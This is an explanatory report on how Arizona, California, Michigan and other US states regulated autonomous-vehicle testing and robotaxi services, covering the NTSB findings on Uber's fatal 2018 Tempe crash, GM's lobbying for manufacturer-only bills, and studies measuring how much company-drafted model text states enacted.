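Governor Doug Ducey announced Executive Order 2015-09 on August 25, 2015, at a joint press conference with Uber. The order directed state agencies to support the testing and operation of self-driving vehicles on public roads and encouraged universities to run pilot programs. According to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, a licensed person authorized by the company had to monitor the vehicle but could do so from elsewhere. The order set up an oversight committee and let the Arizona Department of Transportation add rules if needed, but it did not tell the department to require applications.

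Arizona advertised how little it required of companies testing self-driving vehicles. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) said that "there are no special permits or licensing required" and that nothing in state law prevented testing. It also described the committee's task as creating "the most supportive environment possible" for companies while promoting public safety. 12 News reported that the committee had met once by March 2018.

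Harris thought the order looked "to have been written with Uber in mind." It allowed a remote operator when other states with testing laws required a driver in the car, and Uber's chief executive had talked openly about saving the cost of a driver. At the press conference, Uber also announced a $25,000 donation to the University of Arizona and promised to fund research there. Bryant Walker Smith thought the company had probably suggested this approach. He took the campus pilots to mean slow shuttles in a confined area, which would limit the danger to the public. Uber later ran tests on ordinary city streets at up to 45 miles per hour, and Arizona officials needed no new rule to allow them.

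### What the Uber emails show

Emails between Uber and Ducey's staff, which became public after the 2018 crash, show a close relationship. VOA's *Emails Detail Arizona Governor's Relationship With Uber* reports that the governor's staff set up meetings for the company, helped it with city officials over an airport ban, and got the governor's office to tweet a message Uber had suggested about its food delivery service. Uber invited a senior aide to work from its San Francisco offices, but the aide did not take up the offer.

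The emails these news organizations describe don't establish who wrote the executive order. None shows Uber drafting or editing the text, so Uber's influence on the wording remains an inference. Ducey had already ordered a state agency to stop citing Uber's drivers under the taxi laws, and had pushed through a law legalizing ride-hailing that his predecessor had vetoed. He was Uber's ally before self-driving cars came up, so he may have needed little persuading.

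The dispute over secrecy concerns an August 2016 email that 12 News obtained through its own records request. In it, an Uber executive told Ducey's deputy chief of staff that the company would start testing "some self-driving functionality" that weekend, with safety drivers at the wheel. The executive also asked for the name of "someone discreet" in the Phoenix police whom Uber could alert.

Ducey's spokesman called the allegation of secret testing "100 percent false." In a statement to ABC15 for *Emails detail close relationship between Governor Ducey and Uber*, the governor's office pointed out that Ducey had signed the order a year earlier, and that a local newspaper had reported self-driving tests on Arizona roads four days before the email. Waymo's cars had also been on the streets since April. The governor was right that the state's general policy was public. But Uber told the governor's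 office about the start of its own tests without telling the public, and Arizona had no reporting requirement that would have made this information public.

### Uber leaves San Francisco

In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without applying for a California permit. Twenty other manufacturers were testing in the state with permits, according to The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet*.

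Uber argued that it needed no permit because people partly operated its cars. California's rules applied to vehicles that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California* explained, and Uber's cars had someone monitoring them. Nevada's draft rules had made a similar distinction. But the permit required a safety driver, so if having one exempted a car, almost no test car would have needed a permit.

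After a week, the department revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars because the company had not properly marked them as test vehicles. The department's director also promised to speed up Uber's permit application if the company applied, KQED reported. California was offering Uber the same permit that other companies had accepted.

Uber stopped the pilot and promised to redouble its "efforts to develop workable statewide rules" (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco*). The next day it sent the cars to Arizona by truck and said it was excited to have Ducey's support (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*). When three of the Volvos arrived at the state capitol, Ducey told reporters that California might not want Uber but Arizona did. Uber later got a California permit too and tested in both states until the crash.

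### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On March 18, 2018, at 9:58 p.m., Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix, away from any crosswalk. An Uber Volvo XC90 was approaching in autonomous mode on a mapped test route. A 44-year-old safety driver sat alone in the car. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
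|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected Herzberg; the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object; the software treated it as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | She became an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around her |
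| 1.2 | 43 | She became a bicycle directly in the car's path; the software recognized an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | The software planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | 39 | The safety driver began to steer |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path from the object's type and earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

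Two decisions by Uber then left the car without effective emergency braking. The first concerned its own software. When a situation called for braking harder than about 0.7 times the force of gravity, the system did nothing for one second, without warning the driver, while it checked for a false alarm or waited for the driver to act. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

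The other decision was to switch off Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's later simulations, its own system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so the result is optimistic, but an independent track test by Thatcham Research also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow significantly.

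The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down toward it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid hitting her.

### Uber's safety management

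The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also found that Uber should have expected such lapses. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they become worse at it as the machine improves, a problem known as automation complacency.

Uber had weakened its safeguards against driver distraction. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee rode in each car to record unusual events. Uber then gave that job to the driver, who used a simpler tablet, so that it could put more cars on the road. The change removed a second observer whose presence might have discouraged phone use. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed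 this driver's recordings before the crash.

The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB listed these failures as contributing causes, along with the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs.

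### The suspension

Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city immediately after the crash. Eight days later, Ducey ordered the state to suspend Uber's testing. In a letter quoted in *Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona’s Governor* (Korosec, 2018), he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. Uber decided not to renew its California permit, and it closed its Tempe operation in May.

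Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December with two people per car and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. It had removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's braking switched on. It had solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars. According to Uber's simulation, the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

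Arizona changed less. On March 1, 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, Ducey had issued a second order, 2018-04, which required companies testing with nobody in the car to state in writing that they met a few basic conditions. The state had no process for checking these statements, and a company with a person in the car did not have to submit one. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit testing applications that included a plan for managing inattentive drivers, and have experts review the applications. When the investigation ended in November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had. In 2021 the legislature wrote much of the second order into law, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

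### What each state could know and stop

California knew which companies were testing and received their crash reports and yearly disengagement counts. Arizona registered test cars like any others and required no reports, so its officials knew only what companies chose to tell them. Both states could stop a company from testing. California revoked Uber's registrations within about a week over a missing permit, before anyone was hurt. Arizona's governor suspended Uber with a single instruction, but he had no regular source of information that might have led him to act sooner.

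The evidence does not show that a California-style permit would have saved Herzberg. Uber was also testing in San Francisco in early 2018, and its other cars of the same Volvo model ran the same software as the one in Tempe. California's permit had not made Uber fix that software. The conditions that the NTSB lists for the permit do not include a second person in the car or working automatic brakes. The safety driver in Tempe had completed at least three weeks of training, and an annual count of disengagements would not have shown that she was watching her phone.

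A stricter review might have done more. In July 2018, Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary one that asked applicants how they would deal with tired or inattentive drivers. All six companies that applied had to send more information before the state approved them. Honest answers from Uber would have exposed its weak supervision if the reviewers had understood them. But Pennsylvania's officials knew what to ask partly because of the Tempe crash that killed Herzberg, and the NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether any state's testing rules reduced crashes.

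## General Motors' state bill and its rivals' response, 2016–2019

California and Arizona had dealt mostly with testing. In 2016 General Motors sought a law in Michigan, its home state, for the next stage, a taxi service without drivers. The company was developing a fleet of self-driving Chevrolet Bolts with Lyft, a ride-hailing company. A bill introduced that May would let manufacturers pick up passengers with such fleets, according to the press report in Consumer Watchdog's *Michigan Moves To Lead Driverless Car Testing*.

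The record of who supplied the text is clearer in Michigan than in Nevada or Arizona. Kirk Steudle, director of the state's transportation department, said that GM and other automakers had developed the legislation. The automakers presented it to his department and to Senator Mike Kowall, who introduced it, as Korosec reported in *Michigan Just Passed the Most Permissive Self-Driving Car Laws in the Country* (2016).

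The Detroit Regional Chamber's *Legislative Update* (2016) openly praised the "public-private collaboration" behind the bills and recommended it to other states. The Senate committee held its hearing at Nexteer, an auto supplier, which testified in favor along with GM and Ford. The committee approved all four bills without opposition. The main bill later passed the House 105 to 2, according to MichiganVotes' *2016 Senate Bill 995* (2016). The package became law that December.

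### What the four bills allowed

Senate Bill 995 repealed a 2013 ban on automated driving outside research and testing. Repeal alone would have returned Michigan to "flexible ambiguity," Bryant Walker Smith wrote in an essay that September, Robohub's *Michigan's automated driving bills* (2016). But the bill also said that an automated vehicle may operate on the state's streets and highways, which made it an express authorization. The official analysis, the Michigan Legislature's *Automated Vehicles; Driving & Testing* (2017), sets out its other main provisions:

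- A company could test with nobody in the car if someone monitored it and could "promptly" take control. The car also had to be able to reach a safe state if that person did not.
- "On-demand automated motor vehicle networks," meaning robotaxi services, could operate on public roads.
- Through 2022, no local government could impose a fee, registration, franchise or regulation on such a network.
- Trucks could travel in electronically coordinated groups, called platoons, if the operator filed a plan and neither the state police nor the transportation department rejected it within 30 days.
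- Makers of vehicles and driving systems were not liable for modifications that someone else made without their consent.

Senate Bill 996 created the "SAVE project" (short for "safe autonomous vehicle"), a robotaxi service that only a "motor vehicle manufacturer" could run. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill No. 996* (2016), the manufacturer certified its own eligibility. It had to own or control every vehicle in the fleet and equip each one with an automated driving system, automatic crash notification and a data recorder. It also certified that the fleet complied with state and federal law and could obey traffic laws. Once it notified the state of its chosen area, it could start immediately. The legislature's fiscal analysts noted that the state did not have to approve the certification or spend anything on monitoring the service.

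In return, the manufacturer had to insure each vehicle and assume liability whenever the driving system was at fault while in control, subject to Michigan's no-fault insurance law. This helped crash victims, who might otherwise have had to work out whether the owner, the passenger or the software company should pay. It probably cost GM less than it appears to, because a company that builds both the car and its software would face many of these claims anyway. The section includes no method for deciding whether the system was at fault.

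The state would learn little from a SAVE project. The manufacturer had to keep incident records and send "periodic summaries" to the state and to NHTSA, but the law didn't say how often. It also let the manufacturer decide how many seconds before a crash the recorder had to cover, whereas Nevada's 2011 draft had specified 30. Steudle defended asking for less, telling Fortune that the data California published meant nothing to anyone but an expert and mainly gave one company's information to another. This is a fair criticism of disengagement counts, but a weaker reason for keeping crash reporting requirements so vague.

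The other two bills were narrower. Senate Bill 997 exempted roads at mobility research centers from rules for private roads open to the public, which helped a planned test site at Willow Run, a former bomber factory. Senate Bill 998 protected mechanics from product liability suits if they repaired an automated vehicle to the manufacturer's specifications.

### The definition that decided who could run a robotaxi service

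Everything in the SAVE project depended on the meaning of "motor vehicle manufacturer." The legislature changed the rules on entry twice in six months.

| Version | Who could run an expressly authorized robotaxi service |
|---|---|
| As introduced, May 25 | Companies that had "manufactured and distributed" vehicles certified to federal safety standards |
| As the Senate passed it, September 7 | The same companies, plus networks using vehicles that such a manufacturer "supplied or controlled" |
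| As enacted, December 9 | All of these, plus companies that had built certified automated vehicles in the United States, tested them for 1 million miles on public roads and obtained $10 million in insurance |

The word "distributed" in the original text of the Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 995* (2016) largely determined which companies could run an authorized network. GM could have run one, but Uber could not, and neither could Google, which had built a prototype car but did not sell cars. Smith pointed out that the original bills did not forbid other driverless taxi services. Those services would have lacked the express authorization that made the law worth having.

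The Senate's version, the Michigan Legislature's *Substitute for Senate Bill No. 995* (2016), covered companies that obtained their cars from a manufacturer, which would suit Uber, which was using Volvos, and Google, which was building 100 minivans with Fiat Chrysler. But it left both companies dependent on a carmaker, and it kept the old definition. On September 13 John Krafcik, the head of Google's self-driving project, wrote to the House committee that the definitions "could be read to exclude" companies like his. Auto Service World's *Google Seeks Amendment To Michigan Driverless Car Bills* quotes the letter, in which he called the amendments crucial to investment in the state.

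The committee widened the definition. Google had registered its support by September 20, according to the Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Autonomous and Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016). The same document shows that the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, supported the other three bills but stayed neutral on Senate Bill 996, which GM backed.

Accounts differ on who won the change. *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested* (Lowy, 2017) credits complaints from Waymo, as Google's project was renamed that December. *Bill backed by GM would prohibit tech companies from testing autonomous vehicles* (Vision Systems Design, 2017) credits both Waymo and Uber. The new conditions suited Waymo better. It had logged more than 2 million miles by February 2017, while Uber had started testing much more recently. Steudle thought both companies were comfortable that they could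 qualify. Uber still condemned the "anti-tech protectionist elements" of Senate Bill 996, though it conceded that Senate Bill 995 resolved many of its objections.

The compromise that admitted Waymo also made it hard for later newcomers to qualify. The Michigan Legislature's *House Substitute for Senate Bill No. 995* (2016) required 100 times the mileage that Nevada's 2011 draft had required before testing. The two requirements are not directly comparable, because Michigan's applied to running a public service and a startup could build up its miles by testing in the state. A startup could also use a manufacturer's vehicles. But without a carmaker as a partner or supplier, it would need years of testing and a great deal of money to get the permission that GM received because it had sold cars.

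### Smith's criticism of the drafting

Smith welcomed the repeal of the ban but called much of the rest of the bill "a mess." One problem was that two definitions were circular. The bill defined an on-demand network as a service connecting passengers to vehicles in "participating fleets." Outside a SAVE project, it defined a participating fleet as manufacturer-supplied vehicles operating in an on-demand network.

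As a result, the bills could be read in several incompatible ways. Automated driving might be lawful everywhere, or only in research and in these networks. Any company might be free to run a driverless taxi service, or it might have to partner with a manufacturer or at least buy a manufacturer's vehicles. Cities might be able to tax and regulate driverless taxis only when no manufacturer was involved, in which case an independent startup would face local rules that GM would not.

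The bills also made it unclear who was driving. Michigan's code already counted a person who caused an automated vehicle to move as its operator. Under the new text, the automated driving system "shall be considered the driver or operator" for deciding whether the vehicle obeyed traffic law. Smith found that the terms could also cover the company running the service, the engineer who started the car and even the passenger. The ambiguity matters because software cannot pay a fine or go to prison. The manufacturer's promise to assume liability helped only in SAVE projects, and Smith noted that the bills did not settle who was responsible for a traffic violation that caused no crash.

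Under another clause, the system "shall be deemed to satisfy electronically all physical acts" the law required of a driver. The drafters may have meant that software could obey the law by different means than a person would. Smith thought the words more naturally meant that the system satisfied every such requirement even if it did not achieve the same result. If a law required drivers to get out and help someone they had injured, the clause, read literally, would treat the car as having helped.

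Smith was writing about the Senate's version, but the circular definitions and the "deemed" clause remained in the enacted text. He told Fortune in December that the language was so unclear he could not say what it did. Still, he found it exciting that the bills suggested at least one major carmaker was close enough to launching a driverless taxi service to spend money on a law for it.

### The copies in other states

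After losing part of its original bill in Michigan, GM took the full text to other states. In early 2017 legislators introduced similar bills in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and Tennessee, without the compromise that had made Waymo eligible. *The SAVe Act* (Lange, Licht and colleagues, 2017) adds a sixth state, Oregon, whose bill defined a manufacturer more broadly.

Harry Lightsey, a GM lobbyist, told the Associated Press, "These bills aren't being introduced at GM's urging." But legislators in four states told the same reporter that GM's lobbyists had asked them to sponsor bills. Mike Zalewski, the Illinois sponsor, told The Wall Street Journal that GM had approached him, described its success in Michigan and called Chicago a big market. "We went from there," he said in the interview, which is quoted in Reason's *General Motors Wants to Outlaw Silicon Valley Self-Driving Car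 Competition*.

The bill's Maryland sponsor, William Ferguson, hoped that GM would expand a transmission plant near Baltimore. He said GM's lobbyists had told him the company would look more favorably on expanding in a state with less restrictive laws. After the Associated Press asked GM about the plant, Ferguson clarified that the company had made no explicit promise. Google's lobbyist had offered Nevada a similar prospect in 2011.

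Lowy also traced GM's contributions to the sponsors:

| Legislator | State | Contributions from GM |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sandoval | Illinois | $3,500 |
| Mark Green (through his political action committee) | Tennessee | $3,000 |
| Tom Demmer | Illinois | $2,500 |
| Mike Zalewski | Illinois | $2,000 |
| William Lamberth | Tennessee | $2,000 |

Lamberth received his contribution a month before introducing his bill. He said it had nothing to do with his decision, and Zalewski also denied any connection. The $13,000 total is small for a company of GM's size, and the timing of one check does not prove a bargain. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as free staff work explains the episode better. GM offered busy legislators a finished bill, an example of its success elsewhere and the hope of jobs. GM also had an advantage over Waymo in its dealerships, many of which had close ties to local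 politicians.

Some legislators turned GM down. Faith Winter, a Colorado representative, said she and her colleagues did not want to "pick winners and losers." In January 2017, Arizona legislators met with the governor's staff, GM, Waymo, Uber, Lyft and other companies, and everyone except GM opposed GM's proposal. Bob Worsley, who chaired the Senate transportation committee, called it "a protectionist measure for everybody in manufacturing." Arizona already let all these companies test, so a GM bill would have done little except give the state a way to exclude some of them.

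### The argument over safety

GM defended the restriction as a safety measure. Lightsey argued that public acceptance would be critical and that one unsafe vehicle could have very harmful repercussions. Google's team had the same fear in 2011. In The Drive's *GM Backing Bills That Could Block Uber, Waymo from Testing Self-Driving Cars*, he said that participants needed the background to protect the public and that GM had been making safe cars for 50 years.

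The fear was reasonable, as Uber's fatal crash in Tempe showed a year later, but the manufacturer rule was a poor way to screen for the danger. Uber's failures were in its software and its supervision of safety drivers, and a history of selling conventional cars is little evidence of competence in either. According to Gardner Business Media's *Pending State Laws on Self-Driving Cars Could Block Non-Carmakers*, GM said it wanted to stop "fly-by-night" startups, not established companies such as Uber or Waymo. If so, the Michigan compromise already had suitable wording, which allowed an experienced newcomer to qualify. The copied bills left that wording out, and Audi's head of government affairs said GM had been unwilling to have the bills modified.

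Some carmakers also opposed the bills. The Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, whose members were Ford, Lyft, Uber, Volvo and Waymo, said the bills would "favor one company." Ford and Lyft had supported the Michigan package. Audi worried that a law written for driverless cars might exclude its partly automated car, which needed a person ready to take over.

Lange and colleagues, four antitrust lawyers at the firm WilmerHale, published the most detailed criticism of GM's bill. They argued that "distributed" might mean sold through dealers, which could exclude even some companies that built cars. They also thought that the required crash notification technology seemed tailored to systems like GM's OnStar. The article names no client and does not establish whether any of GM's rivals paid the firm. It includes a disclaimer that its opinions do not necessarily reflect those of the firm or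 its clients.

GM's rivals cited California's disengagement reports to show that technology companies had driven hundreds of thousands more autonomous miles than carmakers, and that their test drivers had taken control less often. The mileage is useful evidence of experience, but disengagement rates cannot reliably rank companies. The rivals also objected that versions of the bill protected carmakers, but not their competitors, from liability for other people's modifications. The law Michigan enacted gave developers of driving systems the same protection.

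### Laws open to any company

GM's rivals may have preferred no statute to a different one. Google had campaigned for a statute in Nevada, but Chris Urmson later told a US Senate committee that in most places "the best action is to take no action." Uber said it was too early for states to prescribe laws. If a state was going to legislate anyway, the rivals' next best option was a law that authorized driverless cars without restricting who could operate them.

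Texas passed such a law in 2017, Senate Bill 2205. It treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law, even if the owner is not in the car. The vehicle must carry the state's ordinary level of insurance, have a recording device, and be able to obey traffic laws. The 2017 law required no permit and barred cities and state agencies from adding their own rules on how automated vehicles operate.

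That year, Tennessee and Georgia, where GM's text had been introduced, also passed laws that did not reserve driverless operation for carmakers. Tennessee treated the driving system as the driver and required $5 million in liability coverage. Georgia defined the operator to include anyone who causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move with its system engaged. These laws removed the advantage GM had sought, but neither required a special operating permit, so state agencies still had no chance to examine a company before its cars carried the public.

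### The Uniform Law Commission's alternative

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of unpaid lawyers appointed by state governments, proposed a different arrangement in its *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019). The commission drafts model laws for all the states and takes comments from interested groups. Smith was the drafting committee's reporter, the expert who assists with the text.

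The act requires a company to volunteer as the legal driver, which settles a question that Michigan had confused. An owner may register an automated vehicle only if an "automated-driving provider" has designated the vehicle as one of its own. If a family buys such a car, for example, the family registers it, but the carmaker, as provider, can be the legal driver whenever the system is in control and would then receive any speeding ticket.

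A company can qualify as a provider if it has taken a substantial part in developing a driving system, submitted a safety self-assessment to NHTSA, or registered with NHTSA as a maker of vehicles or equipment. GM, Waymo and a small startup could each meet one of these conditions. The company must then declare, under penalty of perjury, that sufficient evidence shows its system can obey the rules of the road.

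The state agency keeps much more power than under the company-backed laws. It can investigate the provider at the provider's expense and refuse or withdraw recognition at any time, and the burden of proof is on the company.

| | Michigan's SAVE project | Texas, 2017 | Uniform act, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may run a service | Manufacturers, as the law defines them | Any company that meets the vehicle requirements | Any company whose vehicles have a recognized provider |
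| Legal driver | The driving system | The system's owner | The provider |
| Insurance | Ordinary vehicle coverage; manufacturer assumes liability when the system is at fault | Ordinary coverage | Ordinary coverage |
| State approval | None; the company gives notice | None | The agency must recognize the provider |
| City rules | Barred through 2022 | Barred | Not expressly barred |

The act has no force until a legislature adopts it. The Washington State House Office of Program Research's *Bill Analysis* describes a version that the state's legislature considered. In *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called the act a step in the right direction but advised states to wait for two changes. It feared that a rental company could not become a provider if it bought automated cars without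 helping to develop them. This overlooks that the rental company could own the fleet while the developer served as provider. The institute also objected that the act did not stop cities from making their own rules.

### City rules and other clauses that companies shared

Michigan's bill already preempted city rules when Kowall introduced it. That provision survived every revision, and the only change was a sentence preserving local and state authority over communications equipment along roads. Google's letter was about the definitions, and Uber complained publicly about who could take part. The Michigan Municipal League, which represents cities, registered support for all four bills.

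A robotaxi company has reason to want states to bar local regulation of autonomous vehicles. Cities have long regulated taxis, and a service crossing a metropolitan area could face a different fee or permit in every suburb. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argued that state preemption avoids this patchwork and keeps cities from "getting beyond their depth." In 2015, Tennessee barred local governments from banning autonomous technology. Oklahoma passed a law in May 2019 that dealt only with preemption.

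The case for a single state standard is stronger when the state actually sets one. Under the uniform act, an agency could stop a provider it no longer trusted. Michigan combined its ban on city rules with self-certification, and Senate Bill 996 contained no procedure for suspending a service. Lange and colleagues pointed out that the state could still revoke an unsafe vehicle's registration under its general law. But a city could not require a robotaxi company to obtain a local permit or report its crashes to the city.

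GM's rivals fought the clause that would have shut them out, and they showed legislators who might otherwise have heard only from GM that the safety argument for it was weak. They had no similar reason to fight for city permits, regular crash reports or a state power to suspend service, because these would have applied to them too. Even in Michigan, where the companies disagreed openly, the compromise changed who could enter the market but left the state's control over a SAVE project as weak as before.

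## How much company-drafted text becomes law

GM put one draft bill before several legislatures, but a few cases can't show how often states enact company drafts or how much they change them. The closest measurement comes from ride-hailing. By late 2014, more than 100 local governments had banned or suspended the service at some point, or were about to, and Uber and Lyft wanted statewide laws instead. That December they drafted a model bill through the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where companies and state legislators write such bills together. *Informational lobbying, information asymmetry, and the adoption of the ride-hailing model policy* (Wen, 2024) compared the bill with 86 laws from 49 states. Only Oregon passed none. The average similarity was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

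### What a similarity score measures

Wen used two scores. The simpler one, cosine similarity, reduces each text to a list of word counts. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model bill and a state law contain only three different words:

| | "driver" | "insurance" | "permit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| State law | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The calculation multiplies the two counts for each word and adds the results: (2 × 2) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 8. It then divides that sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Both lists here have a length of √9, or 3, so the score is 8 ÷ (3 × 3), or about 0.89. Scores range from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. The 0.68 average comes from Wen's other score, which used Cortical, a language tool that compares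 the meanings of texts rather than their exact words.

Neither score measures the percentage of a law that legislators copied. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) used cosine similarity in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* to study how states borrow from one another. They warn that any two bills on the same topic will look somewhat alike because they share a vocabulary. The cosine method also ignores word order. Adding "not" to a clause can reverse its meaning while hardly changing the score.

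In one of their examples, Indiana's 2000 safe haven law, which covers parents who give up a newborn, scored 71.2 out of 100 against Texas's 1999 law. Indiana had plainly copied some passages, but it set a lower age limit for the infant and protected the identity of the person who left it. By that standard, 0.68 suggests a lot of borrowing, though the two studies prepared and scored their texts differently. To separate copying from shared vocabulary, a researcher would also need to score a ride-hailing law whose drafters had never seen the model.

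Matching runs of words gives better evidence of copying. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) tested this approach on 500,000 state bills. DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a tool for finding model language in bills, adds two points for each matching word and subtracts one for each mismatch or gap. An exact copy of a 60-word passage scores 120. If legislators replace ten of the words, the score falls to 90, below the cutoff of 100 that the tool's developers found useful. A high cutoff prevents false alarms but misses edited text.

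### Lobbyists, staff and hearings

Wen wanted to know when legislators take more of their text from companies. The study covers all fifty states in each year from 2015 to 2019, or 250 "state-years." For each state-year, Wen counted the lobbyists Uber and Lyft had registered. Spending would have been a less reliable measure because about 33 states did not require lobbyists to report it. The analysis also accounted for other possible influences, including campaign contributions, taxi protests, party control and the share of legislators who belonged to ALEC.

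Two kinds of selection complicate the comparison. Companies choose where to lobby, perhaps sending more people to states where they already have support, and a state that passes no law has no text to compare. Wen addressed both problems with Heckman selection models, which first estimate how likely a state is to attract lobbying or pass a law, then use that estimate to correct the main result. The first step works best when it includes a factor that affects selection but not the law's wording.

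Wen's factor for lobbying was Airbnb's lobbying in the same state, since the home-rental company had similar markets and legal trouble. Replacing it with the looseness of a state's lobbying rules did not change the results. Wen's factor for the passage of a law was whether cities could make certain rules without the state's approval. This choice is open to question because the model bill covered who would have authority to regulate ride-hailing, and a state with independent cities might well rewrite that part.

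The text was more similar when there were more lobbyists, and the strength of this link depended on what other information legislators had. The table shows the predicted increase in similarity when the number of ride-hailing lobbyists rises from average to two standard deviations above average, which is unusually high.

| Condition in the state | Rise when the condition is average or absent | Rise when it is high or present |
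|---|---|---|
| Legislative professionalism | 152% | 29% |
| Public hearing on ride-hailing | 294% | 9% |
| Local press coverage of ride-hailing rules | 172% | 38% |
| Taxi companies' lobbyists | 227% | 195% |

Legislative professionalism is an index of staff, pay and time in session. California, which ranked highest, had about nine staff members for each legislator and paid them almost as much as members of Congress earned. New Hampshire paid its legislators $100 a year, and they met for 45 days.

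Wen concludes that lobbyists mainly supply information, which matters most when legislators have few other sources. This explanation fits the finding that the four conditions did not change the effect of the companies' campaign contributions or user petitions. Taxi companies' lobbyists made surprisingly little difference, although taxi protests were associated with less copying.

The most striking result is that bills with hearings contained less copied text, but this doesn't prove that hearings reduce copying. Taxi companies, drivers, transport officials and academics testified, and may have told legislators things the ride-hailing lobbyists had left out. Committees may also be more likely to hold hearings on bills that already face opposition, and that opposition could explain both the hearings and the changes to the text.

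### Why 294 percent cannot start from 0.68

A rise of 294 percent multiplies the starting score by 3.94. Because the scale stops at 1, the starting score can be no higher than about 0.25. It has to be the score that Wen's model predicts for a state-year with an average number of ride-hailing lobbyists and no hearing, rather than 0.68, the average score of the laws that states passed.

Such a low baseline makes sense if it includes years in which a state passed nothing. The models cover all 250 state-years, of which at most 86 can have had a new law. If the others count as zero, the average is at most about 0.23 (0.68 × 86 ÷ 250). A 294 percent rise from 0.23 gives about 0.92, which is high but possible.

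On this reading, the percentages combine two effects. More lobbyists may have led a state to copy more of the model, or to pass a law in a year when it otherwise would have passed none. The selection correction is meant to deal with this, but zeros in the data would still make the percentages look much larger than the change in any actual law. The zeros would also help explain why Wen's two scores have a correlation of 0.99 even though they measure different things.

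### Who wrote the ride-hailing text, and what it did

Allstate, State Farm, Farmers Insurance and several insurance trade associations helped Uber and Lyft write and promote the model. Most ordinary car policies didn't cover commercial driving, so insurers had their own interest in settling who would pay after a crash. States where these insurers had more lobbyists also passed laws closer to the model. A high score therefore shows borrowing from a text that the two industries had negotiated, but not which industry a given clause favored.

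The score also can't show whether the borrowed words made a bad law, because it treats all matching clauses alike, whatever they do. The model bill required $1 million in liability coverage while a driver was on the way to a passenger or carrying one, which was about what limousines had to carry. It required less while the driver waited for a request. The company, the driver or both could provide the coverage. An injured passenger benefits from this clause no matter who wrote it. The model bill also covered driver background checks, vehicle inspections and what companies had to disclose, and on these subjects a company might want weaker rules than its passengers would.

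### Copied bills in other fields

Ride-hailing was one case of a common practice. In 2019 USA TODAY and The Arizona Republic, working with the Center for Public Integrity, reported that over about eight years legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation. More than 4,000 of the bills benefited industry, and more than 2,100 of the 10,000 became law. One technology company, Airbnb, supported the Goldwater Institute, a conservative group that promoted model bills in four states to strike down local limits on short-term rentals.

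The reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills and compared them with nearly 1 million real ones. According to the Center for Public Integrity, their program looked for shared strings of at least six words and scored each match out of 100. They counted only bills that scored 80 or more, and estimated that legislators had probably copied another 10,000 less completely. The true number is higher, because many groups keep their models private and the program could not detect borrowed ideas that had been reworded. But the 10,000 bills the reporters counted were only about 1 percent of those they searched.

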